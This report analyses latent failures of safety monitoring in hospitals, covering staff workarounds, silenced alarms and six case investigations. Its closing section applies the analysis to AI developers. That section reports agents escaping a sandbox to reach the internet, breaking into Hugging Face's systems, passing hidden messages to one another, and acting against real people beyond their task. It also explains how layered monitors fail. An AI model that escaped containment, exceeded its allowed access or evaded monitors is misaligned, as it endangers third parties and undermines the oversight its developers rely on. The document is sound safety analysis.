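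*Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, which revisits this model after 20 years, adds that staff who know they are cutting corners may return to good practice when the pressure eases, but that the workarounds become entrenched if it continues.

Rasmussen's and Vaughan's explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose nurses on a short-staffed ward start propping open the door of an isolation room. If they do this only because of their workload, they should stop when the ward hires more nurses. If they have come to believe that an open door is harmless, they will probably continue.

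### What observers have seen on the wards

Direct observation provides the best evidence that departures from safety rules are common. Sarah Krein and colleagues watched how staff at two hospitals used gloves, gowns and other precautions against spreading infection. University of Utah Health (2018) announced that the researchers had identified 283 "protocol violations" in 325 observations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital staff don't always use infection prevention gear correctly, study finds* divides these into 102 violations, 144 mistakes in procedure and 37 slips. 2 Minute Medicine explains that only the violations were intentional, which means that 36 percent of the departures were deliberate.

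The study recorded 283 failures in 325 observations but does not report how many observations included a failure. Because one observation could include several, the share may be below 87 percent. Observers also stood outside the room for about 80 percent of the observations (Healio, 2018), so they probably missed some of what happened at the bedside. A count of violations also doesn't show whether staff thought they were doing anything risky.

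*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) came closer to explaining why staff depart from procedure. In the system it studied, a nurse at the bedside scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and a computer warns the nurse if they do not match the prescription. The researchers followed nurses on their rounds, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and examined computer logs at five hospitals. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes.

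Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts or rings on their belts, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. A nurse who does this can give a drug to the wrong patient while the computer records a correct match. The workaround doesn't appear in the log, so a manager who relies on the log will think that staff scan every patient's wristband.

Other workarounds do appear in the logs. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the drug check for 10.3 percent of the medications they recorded and the patient check 4.2 percent of the times they gave a patient medication. The reasons they entered were mostly practical. About 93 percent of the 31,772 drug overrides involved a barcode that was missing, damaged or would not scan. Of the patient overrides, 60 percent involved an unreadable or missing wristband, and 22 percent involved failed batteries or other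 broken equipment.

These entries are not entirely reliable. In 24,620 of the drug overrides, the nurse recorded only that the barcode would not scan, and a nurse in a hurry might enter the same reason without trying very hard to scan it. But the observers saw many of the same obstacles, including carts too large to fit through the door and wristbands that patients had chewed. Retraining nurses without replacing the batteries and labels would probably change little.

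Koppel and colleagues worked out which medication errors each workaround could cause, but they did not measure how often patients were harmed. Their data are from 2003 to 2006. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) cites a newer observational study as evidence that problems with barcode scanning remain widespread. Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024) reports that ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, listed these workarounds among its top ten concerns for 2024. Neither source gives a rate that would show whether workarounds have become more or less common.

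Staff depart from safety rules even in well-run hospitals. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a survey at two highly regarded children's hospitals, where staff reported similar levels of violations in giving medication, and more in emergencies than in routine work. Two hospitals are too few to rule out differences between institutions, and staff may not have reported every violation.

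When staff work around a problem and do not report it, managers have no reason to fix the cause. Sedlar and colleagues cite a study of hospital wards where the online incident reporting system was hard to use and even simple issues took a long time to process. Staff did not report recurring problems, which became part of everyday practice.

### How compliance with a new rule faded

Observations over a few weeks or months can't show whether people followed a rule more closely in the past. *The natural lifespan of a safety policy* (de Saint Maurice, Auroy and Vincent, 2010) tracked compliance with one rule for a year on the anesthesia ward of a French military hospital. The chief anesthetist had told doctors to write down, the day before each operation, which drugs they planned to use and how they would keep the patient's airway open. The doctor who visits a patient before surgery is often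 not the one in the operating room, so a written plan might prevent mistakes.

The researchers checked the records of 717 patients in four periods. Doctors recorded 62 percent of the items before the rule existed and 78 percent in the two weeks after it took effect. Compliance was about the same six months later but had fallen sharply by twelve months. By then, doctors recorded the drugs for starting anesthesia almost as rarely as before the rule.

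Compliance was lower for unscheduled surgery and higher for the first operation of the day, which was usually the most complex. After a year, it was also lower for Monday operations. Those patients needed a visit on Sunday, when a single anesthetist had to see everyone on the next day's list and handle all emergencies. This supports Rasmussen's idea that people drop a rule first where following it takes the most effort. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* similarly traces anesthetists' violations to the rule and the situation as well as the person.

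Compliance also varied from doctor to doctor. Of the four whom the researchers analyzed separately, one hardly ever followed the rule, two followed it at first and then lapsed, and one kept following it very well. De Saint Maurice and colleagues suspect that other doctors followed the example of a senior colleague who lapsed. But with so few doctors, they could not distinguish that influence from everyone tiring of the rule at the same time.

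This is better evidence than a single round of observation, partly because none of the staff except the two anesthetists who ran the study knew that anyone was counting. But there was no comparison ward, and some of the researchers had helped develop the medical version of Rasmussen's model four years earlier. The rule they chose was also easy to abandon, because it required extra paperwork, nobody had shown that it prevented harm, and managers gave no reminders. A rule against operating on the wrong leg might last much longer.

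The result also fits Vaughan's theory less well than it first appears. Doctors mostly went back to their old habits, whereas NASA accepted steadily worse damage. The study did not track whether doctors came to see unwritten plans as less risky. Of four senior anesthetists interviewed at the end, three still saw potential value in the rule but said more urgent work had taken priority. The fourth had never understood what the rule added.

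### When the warning itself becomes normal

Staff can also come to accept a fault in the monitoring. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes an operation in which an anesthesiologist meant to switch off a patient's ventilator for a few seconds so that a surgeon could take an X-ray. The ventilator stayed off, and the patient suffered severe brain damage and later died. No alarm alerted the anesthesiologist, because somebody had set the operating room's alarms to "suspend indefinite".

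Banja, who was an expert witness in the case, suggests that staff may have found the beeping irritating. That is plausible, but it does not show how the setting became accepted. The whole team may have known about it for months, or one person may have changed it without telling the others, who would then have been relying on alarms they believed were working.

Koppel and colleagues found that some nurses silenced the barcode system's warnings because they did not want to disturb patients. Others left the computer in the hallway and took only the scanner to the bedside, where they could not see a warning that they had the wrong patient. *Banja: Shortcuts and normalization of deviance* (2010) cites a study in which about 17 percent of anesthesiologists removed heart or blood pressure monitor cables before the patient woke up. Sedlar and colleagues report that doctors may do this to prepare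 the room for the next operation sooner.

A constant warning can become equally useless. Sedlar and colleagues describe train drivers who pass so many caution signals in a row on some routes that driving under a warning is routine. To keep trains moving faster, the drivers have also changed how they interpret signals, which makes them more likely to pass a stop signal. If a hospital panel's fault light is always on, staff can't tell from it when a second, more serious fault develops.

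Alarm limits can also drift. Suppose passing elevators keep setting off an isolation room's pressure alarm at 2.5 pascals, so a technician lowers the limit to 1. Nobody falls ill, and when the alarm becomes a nuisance again, the next technician takes 1 pascal as the normal setting and lowers it to 0.5. Each change is small, but the room has lost most of its margin. Dartmouth also chose an unusually low limit for its oxygen alarms, but it then tracked rescues, transfers to intensive care and deaths. A hospital needs a check like this to know whether a lower limit is safe.

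New staff on a ward may notice problems that their colleagues no longer see. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a hospital interviewee recalls a clinician who had found the process for obtaining blood for transfusion looser than at other hospitals, and who said that people accept it after a while. New staff can therefore serve as an independent check, but only briefly, and only if they speak up. Banja cites a 2005 study of more than 1,700 health professionals, who found it between difficult and impossible to confront colleagues about problems such as rule-breaking.

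Banja argues that supervisors may also play down such findings when they report to senior managers, because they fear that violations will make the unit look bad. The managers who could pay to repair a fault may then not know about it, even when everyone on the ward does.

### What the review of 33 studies supports

Barkett and colleagues cite a review by Sedlar and colleagues as consistent evidence, across every industry it examined, for the mechanisms Barkett's team describes. Sedlar and colleagues are more cautious. Their review covers 33 papers, 14 of them on health care, and most develop ideas or discuss past accidents without presenting new data. Twenty-one used data collected by others, and seven of the remaining 12 were case studies. A single researcher coded the papers, nobody rated their quality, and the framework drawn from them is untested.

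The search also included only papers that discussed the normalization of deviance or of risk, so it is unsurprising that they described it in every industry, and the review can't show how many organizations avoided it. The industries also differed. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 health care papers. People growing used to risk appeared in only 3 of them, compared with 8 of 9 papers on energy and process industries.

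The review's seven themes include production pressure and a lack of negative consequences, which correspond to two of Barkett and colleagues' four mechanisms. The other two mechanisms, structural secrecy and weakened oversight, are not separate themes. The review is therefore a useful summary of what researchers suspect, but it adds little evidence that they are right.

### Hindsight, harmless shortcuts and helpful workarounds

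After an accident, investigators know which anomaly mattered, and *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* observes that people nearly always identify early warning signals after a disaster. In defence of Vaughan's account, the erosion reports, the waivers and the engineers' objections at NASA all existed before the launch. This shows that the signs were not invented afterward, but not that the O-rings stood out at the time. To know that, one would also have to examine the anomalies that NASA accepted and that never caused an accident.

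Hospital research often has the same problem. ASHRM cites an analysis of 245 closed malpractice claims, which found that violations of standards and a poor safety culture were common themes. People rarely sue when nothing went wrong, so the analysis had no comparison group of similar patients who were unharmed. If doctors had violated standards just as often when treating unharmed patients, the violations would explain little about who was injured.

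Most departures from rules do no visible harm. De Saint Maurice and colleagues cite research on airline crews in which deliberate noncompliance made up 45 percent of all errors and violations, but only 6 percent of these cases affected the flight. A defender of Vaughan's theory would say that many rules matter only on rare occasions. If an anesthesiologist forgets to restart a ventilator in 1 of every 10,000 operations, a muted alarm makes no difference in the other 9,999. Uneventful operations are therefore weak evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary, but some of the rules that staff skip may protect nobody.

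Breaking a rule can even help the patient. Banja describes a phlebotomist who tore the fingertip off one glove to feel for a newborn's vein, because missing the vein would mean sticking the baby again. The practice spared some babies pain but exposed them to a risk of infection, and judging it would require weighing one against the other. *Compliance and initiative* describes workers producing radioactive drugs who agreed on their own steps for dealing with leaks that the written procedures gave them no way to handle.

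*Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* notes that people sometimes violate procedures with good intentions. Researchers disagree on how to classify such behavior. Fewer than 30 percent of the studies reviewed in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* defined "workaround", and the definitions ranged from unsafe behavior to a benefit for patients. A hospital that counts every workaround as a failure may eliminate some that make up for a badly designed system.

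Amalberti and colleagues' model is consistent with all of this, because it allows departures to stabilize or recede as well as lead to harm. But that flexibility makes it hard to refute. Someone applying the model can attribute an accident on a ward to practice that had drifted too far, and the lack of one to practice that had stabilized or has not caused an accident yet. Barkett and colleagues concede that Vaughan's theory has a similar weakness, because the full evidence for it exists only after a failure.

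### A study that could decide between the explanations

To test these theories, researchers would have to start measuring before any incident and include wards that never have one. Propped-open isolation room doors would be a good subject, because a cheap sensor can record them around the clock. The main theories predict different patterns. One theory, proposed in *'Broken hospital windows'*, is that visible disorder encourages people to break other rules too.

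| Explanation | When staff should prop doors open more often | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have learned that it seems harmless (Vaughan) | As uneventful weeks pass, even at a steady workload | Showing staff that air is flowing out |
| Cost and workload pressure (Rasmussen) | When the ward is short of staff | More staff, or an easier way through the door |
| Spreading disorder | After other rules lapse on the same ward | Restoring order on the ward in general |
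| Forgetting | As time passes since training | A simple reminder |

Researchers could randomly assign wards to receive nothing, a reminder of the rule, or the reminder with smoke-test results from their own rooms. They would follow the wards for at least a year, since compliance in the French hospital held up for the first six months. They would also record staffing on each shift and regularly ask nurses how dangerous they think an open door is. If Vaughan is right, nurses' estimates of the danger should fall before or alongside their compliance, and the reminder with smoke-test results should improve compliance more than the reminder alone. If the estimates stay high while doors stand open on busy shifts, Rasmussen's explanation would fit better.

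Infections would be too rare to use as the outcome, so the researchers would measure airflow instead. They would have to step in whenever air flowed out of a room with an infectious patient, which would interrupt the uneventful record they were trying to study. They could avoid this by using rooms without infectious patients, but nurses might reasonably care less about those doors.

A cheaper study could use the dates on which hospitals changed their alarm limits. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies' safety policies, checking whether revisions follow new safety information or competitive events. In a hospital, researchers could check whether staff loosened a limit after a test showed it was safe, or after a run of complaints and short-staffed shifts. They would need to include every change, whether or not a patient was later harmed.

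## Investigations of hospital failures that monitoring missed

Investigating a single failure means starting from a loss and tracing it back through the monitoring chain, which can show how a particular warning failed in more detail than an audit or an alarm log can. The six cases here date from 2008 to 2026. Government inspectors or regulators examined four of them, the fifth comes from a national incident database, and the sixth, involving a freezer of human brains, is based on what staff told reporters.

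### A freezer that read −79 °C

On May 31, 2012, an assistant director of the Harvard Brain Tissue Resource Center, at McLean Hospital near Boston, opened a freezer and found the brains inside thawing. The temperature was 7 °C, but the display outside read −79, according to Campus Safety's *Foul Play Not Ruled Out in Brain Bank Freezer Malfunction*. The freezer had probably failed three days earlier, and staff checked the alarm systems twice a day, so about six checks had found nothing wrong.

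Two alarms had also failed to go off. BioSpace's *Rare Brain Samples Lost in Freezer Failure, Mclean Hospital Reveals* notes that they were on separate circuits. Separate circuits protect against an electrical fault in one of them, but not against a bad sensor that both alarms use. A faulty shared sensor would explain the wrong display and both silent alarms, but this is a guess. When The Transmitter's *Loss of autism brain samples highlights need for donations* described the failure as apparently "an unfortunate series of events", the investigation was still under way and the center's director had not ruled out foul play. Whatever the cause, a second thermometer with its own probe would have been an independent check.

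About 150 brains thawed, including 54 from people with autism. The center had cut 32 of those 54 in half and kept one half in preservative outside the freezer, which limited the loss, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Thaw At Brain Bank Deals Setback To Autism Research* (2012). One neuroscientist still thought the damage could slow autism research by ten years. Dunning's *Brain Bank Defrost* reports that the director told the Boston Globe the samples had been unusually concentrated in one freezer. The center had 24 freezers, so spreading the autism samples evenly would have put only two or three in each.

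### A heart unit that lost its data

*Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) describes two outages of the central system in a heart intensive care unit. The system, which displays and records data from many patients at once, lost contact with its server at about 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on January 18, 2026. During both outages it did not show or store live data, and it gave no alert that the connection was lost. Staff discovered the problem at 4 p.m., when they tried to look back at the recordings. A specially trained colleague followed the restart instructions, but the system froze and the IT department had to restart the main computer.

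Nobody identified any harm to patients, but the lost recordings were the best evidence of whether a dangerous rhythm had occurred. The central system supplements bedside observation, so staff may still have been watching the patients. The incident report gives neither the length of each outage nor what the central screens showed. If the screens went blank, nobody was looking at them, but a screen frozen on a normal heartbeat could have reassured someone who looked.

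Jabin recommends an automatic alert for a lost connection that goes to the unit and the IT department at the same time and is easy to distinguish from patient alarms. Storing the data locally during an outage would also help investigators learn afterward whether anyone had been in danger, though it would not warn nurses at the time.

### Eighteen months of radiation overdoses

Because of a CT scanner setting, 206 patients at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles received about eight times the expected radiation dose over 18 months. The hospital used the scans to measure blood flow in the brains of patients who might have had a stroke. FDA's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2009) gives the expected dose as 0.5 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation.

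The hospital had replaced the scanner's original instructions for this scan and misunderstood a default setting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital error leads to 206 radiation overdoses*. Every patient who had the scan after that got the higher dose. Other kinds of scan on the same machine were unaffected, so staff had no machine-wide sign of trouble. State officials later found that changes to the settings of three scanners had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", as California Healthline's *State Report Faults Cedars-Sinai for CT Scanner Error* reports.

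Anyone who compared the first patient's dose with the expected one would have seen the error. At County-USC, another Los Angeles hospital with overdoses, the dose appeared on the technologists' screen, but nobody had trained them to watch it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Two more hospitals report CT scan radiation overdoses*. The machine measured and displayed the dose, but nobody compared it with a limit.

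Cedars-Sinai began to investigate its CT overdoses only because of hair loss, which is not a common side effect of CT scans, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The overdoses had continued from February 2008 to August 2009. By October 2010 the FDA knew of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, and it warned that overdoses too small to cause visible injury might go undetected. If the Cedars-Sinai error had doubled the dose instead of multiplying it by eight, it could have lasted much longer.

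### An alarm in an empty laboratory

The fertility clinic of University Hospitals, near Cleveland, kept eggs and embryos in a tank cooled by liquid nitrogen, with alarms set to sound above −160 °C. Federal inspectors reconstructed the tank's failure from temperature logs and interviews. On Saturday, March 3, 2018, an employee saw a normal reading at about 1:20 p.m. The temperature began to rise at about 2 p.m. When the same employee returned at about 7:20 the next morning, the tank had been warming for about 17 hours, its alarm was sounding, and the display read −32 °C.

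The tank's remote alarm was supposed to cover the hours when the laboratory was empty by alerting an outside company, which would then call or email the clinic. News 5 Cleveland reports that the clinic had named one contact, although the manufacturer recommended three. That person worked on site only nine days a month and received no message.

Staff told the inspectors that the company had received the alarm but had not passed it on. The hospital's letter to patients instead said that the remote alarm appeared to have been off for some time and that the hospital did not know who had turned it off, according to CBS News' *Fertility Clinic*. A more reliable service would have helped if the company had failed to pass on the alarm, but not if somebody had switched it off at the tank. Two more contacts would have helped only if the company had tried to reach them.

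The remote alarm had already failed weeks earlier, when the tank's automatic filling system broke down. The contact received no remote alert but happened to be in the building and heard the local alarm. Staff began filling the tank by hand, but nobody asked the company why it had not called. Staff said they had last tested the remote alarms in the spring of 2017 but had no record of the test.

The clinic also skipped some simple independent checks. The manufacturer told users to lift the lid every day and look for vapor, a sign that liquid nitrogen was present, and to install a second, separate temperature alarm. Before the failure, staff logged only a morning temperature. A daily look under the lid might have shown whether hand-filling was keeping the tank full, though it would not have revealed a problem that began on Saturday afternoon. Inspectors counted 2,751 eggs and embryos from 930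 patients in the tank. The hospital later put the number of eggs and embryos at more than 4,000.

### A heart monitor with its main alarm off

In January 2010 an 89-year-old man was recovering from abdominal surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. His heart's electrical signals had failed during the operation, so he was on a continuous monitor and due to receive a pacemaker the next day. A nurse found him in crisis during a routine check, and staff could not revive him.

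*Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012) gives the hospital's own account. The crisis alarm, three loud beeps for lethal heart rhythms, was off at the central station, and the volume was off at the bedside. The alarms had been working two days earlier. The monitor did sound a quieter two-beep warning, first for low oxygen and then for a slow heart rate. Both warnings sounded the same, so a nurse who had heard the first might not have realized that the second signaled a new problem.

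The screens displayed a message that the crisis alarm was off, but the nurses did not recognize what it meant. The system was only eight months old, and staff had not known that anyone could switch this alarm off. They believed the monitor would always sound for a lethal rhythm. A patient had died at the same hospital in January 2009 after a faulty monitor did not set off alarms at the nurses' station. Icons and other alarms should have alerted nurses to that fault, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2011).

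Ten nurses at Massachusetts General Hospital could not recall hearing the alarm beeps or seeing the hallway signs during the 20 minutes in which a patient's heart slowed and stopped. The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010) reports that federal investigators concluded alarm fatigue had contributed to the man's death. The hospital agreed. It also found that staff cannot always hear alarms on a busy unit, according to *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem* (Kowalczyk, 2010).

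Alarm fatigue would explain the silent crisis alarm only if someone had turned it off to stop the noise, which administrators doubted. They thought someone might have turned it off by accident while trying to pause it during an earlier emergency, but they never established who had done it or when.

Within a day, the hospital disabled the off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors. It later added speakers, adjusted some settings to reduce nuisance alarms, and ran a campaign with the theme "Every Alarm Warrants Action". Nurses could follow that rule only if the hospital first removed most of the alarms that needed no action.

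### Phones that did not ring

In August 2017 a hospital in Sacramento, California, installed new software that sent heart alarms from two wards, with 48 beds in all, to nurses' mobile phones. The phones were meant to back up the alarms at a central station. But years earlier the hospital had stopped assigning anyone to watch that station, so nurses relied on the phones.

A phone sounded an alert only if it was showing its home screen, and a key pressed by accident in a pocket could take it off that screen. Sometimes it stayed silent even on the home screen. Nurses complained within weeks. Managers repeatedly had engineers test the phones, concluded that the phones worked as designed, and retrained the nurses. The software's log seemed to support their conclusion because it listed the alerts as delivered, but an alert could reach a phone without anyone hearing it.

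Federal inspectors arrived in November 2018. On the morning of their first interviews, a 79-year-old patient's heart rate fell to 39 for six seconds, and the software delivered an alert to four phones, one of them not in use. Her nurse found the alert 12 minutes later, and neither of the nurse's two backup colleagues had heard it. The patient did not need rescuing. The next day the hospital began checking whether nurses had heard each alert, and that day it found that some alerts had made no sound on phones showing the home screen. Engineers had run tests for more than a year without establishing this because they had not reproduced the conditions in which nurses worked.

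The hospital's safety staff had missed the pattern because complaints went to two places. Nurses filed 44 forms about the system with their managers between January and August 2018. The risk department did not see those forms. It had received only 10 incident reports in 18 months and did not consider that a trend. Some senior managers knew about the problem and asked regional executives for different phones, more screens and someone to watch the central station. The executives refused or put off each request.

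A 68-year-old man had died on one of the wards that June. Three alerts went to his nurse's phone in just over a minute, and staff called the emergency team about four minutes after the first. The hospital found conflicting evidence about how quickly people had responded. The inspectors did not establish that a faster response would have saved him.

Once managers accepted that nurses were missing alarms, the unreliable phones were a known hazard and no longer a latent safety failure. Each missed alert was still a latent failure, because for the minutes it went unnoticed, nobody knew that a patient might need help.

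### The six cases side by side

| Link that failed | Case | How long | Who found it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure (wrong display, two silent alarms) | McLean freezer | About 3 days | Manager who opened the door | About 150 brains thawed |
| Measure (central data neither shown nor stored) | Heart intensive care unit | Two outages, found 5 hours after the first began | Staff looking for recordings | No known harm |
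| Compare with a limit | Cedars-Sinai scanner | 18 months | Hospital, after hair loss | At least 206 patients overdosed |
| Signal (remote alarm reached nobody) | Cleveland embryo tank | About 17 hours | First employee to arrive | More than 4,000 eggs and embryos |
| Signal (crisis alarm off) and notice (warning beeps) | Massachusetts General monitor | Alarm off for up to 2 days, beeps unanswered for about 20 minutes | Nurse on a routine check | One death |
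| Signal and notice (silent phones), then confirm the repair | Sacramento phones | At least 15 months | Nurses, then inspectors | Unclear; one death under review |

In every case, people learned of the failure by some means other than the warning they relied on. How long each failure lasted depended largely on when someone next had a reason to look. The Cleveland tank warmed until an employee came to work, and the overdoses continued until the hospital learned of the hair loss. Even a short failure could have grave consequences, since the shortest one in the table ended in a death.

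Staff also tended not to know that their warning system had stopped working. The heart unit had no alert for a lost connection. Massachusetts General had one, but nurses did not understand it. Adding an alert is therefore not enough unless staff know how to respond to it.

Four of the failures came soon after a change: a new monitoring system, new phone software, new scanner instructions and a switch to filling a tank by hand. Extra checks in the weeks after a change are therefore sensible. But this pattern is weak evidence that change causes such failures, because hospitals change equipment and settings constantly, and most investigators never look at the changes that went well.

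Other explanations fit only some of the cases. Investigators blamed an excess of alarms in Boston and Sacramento, but alarm fatigue cannot explain the failure of a freezer whose alarms never sounded. Normalization of deviance might help explain why the Cleveland clinic carried on after its remote alarm first failed, although nobody recorded what staff thought about the risk. At McLean, a spokeswoman said the center had never seen such a failure, so staff had no earlier warning to get used to.

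### What a case report can establish

A single case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. Nurses at Massachusetts General believed that the crisis alarm could not be off, and one death showed that they were wrong. Other hospitals can also use the details of a case to look for the same weakness in their own equipment. An engineer who has read about the McLean freezer failure can check whether a freezer's display and alarms share a sensor, a risk that a national count of freezer failures would not reveal.

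A case report can't show how common a fault is, and neither can the counts of alarm-related deaths. Measuring that requires an audit that also tests equipment with no known problem.

A case report also can't show whether the same faults exist where nothing went wrong. The Cleveland clinic had only one emergency contact, but its case alone can't show whether that makes losing a tank more likely. If 60 percent of all fertility clinics had only one contact, and so did 60 percent of those that lost a tank, having one contact wouldn't help predict which clinics will lose embryos. It might still be a bad idea, but showing that would require a comparison with clinics that kept their tanks cold.

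Massachusetts General could have provided such a comparison. Its engineers inspected every heart monitor after the death, but Bryan and colleagues do not report how many others had the crisis alarm off. If none did, the death came from a rare mistake, but if 50 of the 1,100 did, dozens of patients could have been at the same risk without being harmed. Any hospital that searches its devices for a fault after an accident could publish how many had it, with almost no extra work.

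The cases that reach investigators are also unusual, because they tend to involve a death, a visible injury or a loss that many people care about. The heart unit's outage is an exception, but we know of it only because someone wanted to see old recordings and then filed a report. Many witnesses also have something to protect. University Hospitals declined an interview because of lawsuits, and the scanner's maker, General Electric, said nothing was wrong with its machine. Their accounts may still be true, but their interests are a reason to prefer logs where they exist.

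### How the framework shapes the cause

Investigators often sort their findings using a framework, a ready-made list of possible types of accident causes. Jabin applied five such frameworks to the heart unit's outage.

| Framework | Main nature of the incident | How it classes the late discovery |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization's patient safety classification | Documentation or information | Delayed detection |
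| Health Information Technology Classification System | System availability failure | Delayed detection |
| SEIPS 2.0, a model of work systems | Technology | Process failure |
| Sittig and Singh's model of people and technology | Infrastructure failure | Lack of system monitoring |
| HFACS-Healthcare, a classification of human factors | Technological environment | Unsafe supervision |

All five categories describe the same incident, but a manager could draw different conclusions from each. One who reads "documentation" might refer the incident to the people in charge of medical records. "Unsafe supervision" suggests that someone in management should have been watching the system, and "infrastructure failure" suggests buying a spare server. A hospital that tallies incidents by category would count this one differently depending on the framework it uses.

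Jabin emphasizes that all five frameworks lead to the same main conclusion, that the technology and the organization failed and frontline staff did not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person applied all five to the same short account, which included a summary in which the hospital had already blamed the lost connection and the missing alert. Anything left out of the account would also be missing from all five analyses. The account records that staff followed the restart instructions but not what they were doing between 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., so it can't show whether somebody should have noticed sooner.

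The other investigations also used frameworks, though nobody called them that. The Sacramento inspectors checked whether the hospital met Medicare's conditions, which have headings such as governing body, quality improvement and nursing services. They reported failures under each. Regional managers assumed the phones worked and kept finding that nurses used them incorrectly.

Investigators can compare proposed causes by asking what would have happened without each one. At Massachusetts General, federal investigators stressed alarm fatigue, while Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist at Harvard, asked why a manufacturer would let staff turn off a critical alarm. Without alarm fatigue, a nurse might have answered the two-beep warning, if it was loud enough to hear. If staff had been unable to turn off the critical alarm, the monitor would have sounded its loudest alarm at the central station.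 Nurses who missed 20 minutes of quieter beeps might have missed that alarm too, but removing the off switch took a day and did not require the hospital to know who had used it.

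## Gaps found in the monitoring of AI systems

AI developers have also begun to publish accounts of failures that their monitoring missed. Most involve agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for instance by writing and running code. Developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will do only what they intend, so they watch what it does.

### How developers watch agents

Developers typically use one AI model to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models. Software logs the monitored agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes as it works. A second model or a fixed rule then scores the log for signs of trouble. As AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, a worrying result can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, either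 of which can halt the agent's work.

These steps match the monitoring chain in a hospital and can fail at the same points. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI reached the public internet from its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The times in the table come from Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

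| Step | In AI monitoring | The September 20 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Software logs actions and reasoning | Agent's first successful query (minute 0) |
| Compare with a limit, signal | A model or rule scores the log and raises an alert | Alert after about 12 minutes |
| Notice | A staff member reads the alert | Staff member acknowledged it 3 minutes later |
| Act | Software or a person stops the run | Automatic stop failed; staff ended the run by hand about 2.5 hours after the alert |
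| Confirm the repair | Staff check that the fix works before resuming | OpenAI paused its most capable models and abandoned this one's training |

After 15 minutes, OpenAI knew about the hazard, so the safety failure was no longer latent, but the agent kept running for almost another two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, which may partly explain the delay, since people have little reason to stop a run by hand if they think the software will do it. The three-minute acknowledgement was quick, but one incident can't show whether that was typical or how many other alerts staff were handling.

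OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring, followed by a human response. The first is activation probes, which look for patterns in the numbers a model computes internally, not in its text. The other three are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

How much protection four layers give depends on how they are connected. An added layer can catch problems the others missed if each layer searches all the activity. If each layer receives only what the previous one flagged, an added layer removes false alarms but also loses some real problems. If four such layers each passed on 90 percent of the real problems they received, people would see only about 66 percent of all real problems. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic, which could reveal problems that no layer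 flagged.

### Coverage and speed

OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, began an outside review in July 2026, according to Constantin's *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (2026). A model's behavior changes during these runs as it practices tasks and earns rewards for success, so a developer who monitors only finished models misses the period when new behavior first appears. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

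OpenAI has also tried to fix the step that failed in September. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If staff had had this system on September 20 and had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have run for about 16 minutes after its first query instead of about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Most of those 16 minutes would have passed before the alert, and halting the model faster can't shorten that delay.

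Control Room also handles its own failure differently from many hospital alarms. If it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, it blocks all model requests until service returns, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Staff would soon notice because their work would stop, whereas the switched-off crisis alarm at Massachusetts General left the ward quieter. This protects only against failures of Control Room itself. If a monitor scores a dangerous run as safe, nobody will ask Control Room to stop it. In November, the system covered all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company was extending it to other research.

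Prevention reduces reliance on the monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an external assessment of the agents that AI companies use internally, based partly on information the companies shared. It considered whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment would be a latent safety failure almost by definition. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one, which does not mean that anyone had found one.

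Organizations that test AI systems have also had gaps in their monitoring. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest tests and made several changes, including monitoring the tests in real time, before resuming most of its work.

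### The July 2026 breach as a failure of detection

During a test of hacking skill in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do.

There had been signs for two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service, a use nobody had intended. On July 4, their activity overloaded the service and caused an outage, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The outage was hard to miss, and staff responded by deleting the messages, revoking compromised credentials and fixing the flaw that the agents had used. But repairing the service did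 not change how the agents behaved when they got stuck on a task, and the break-in followed.

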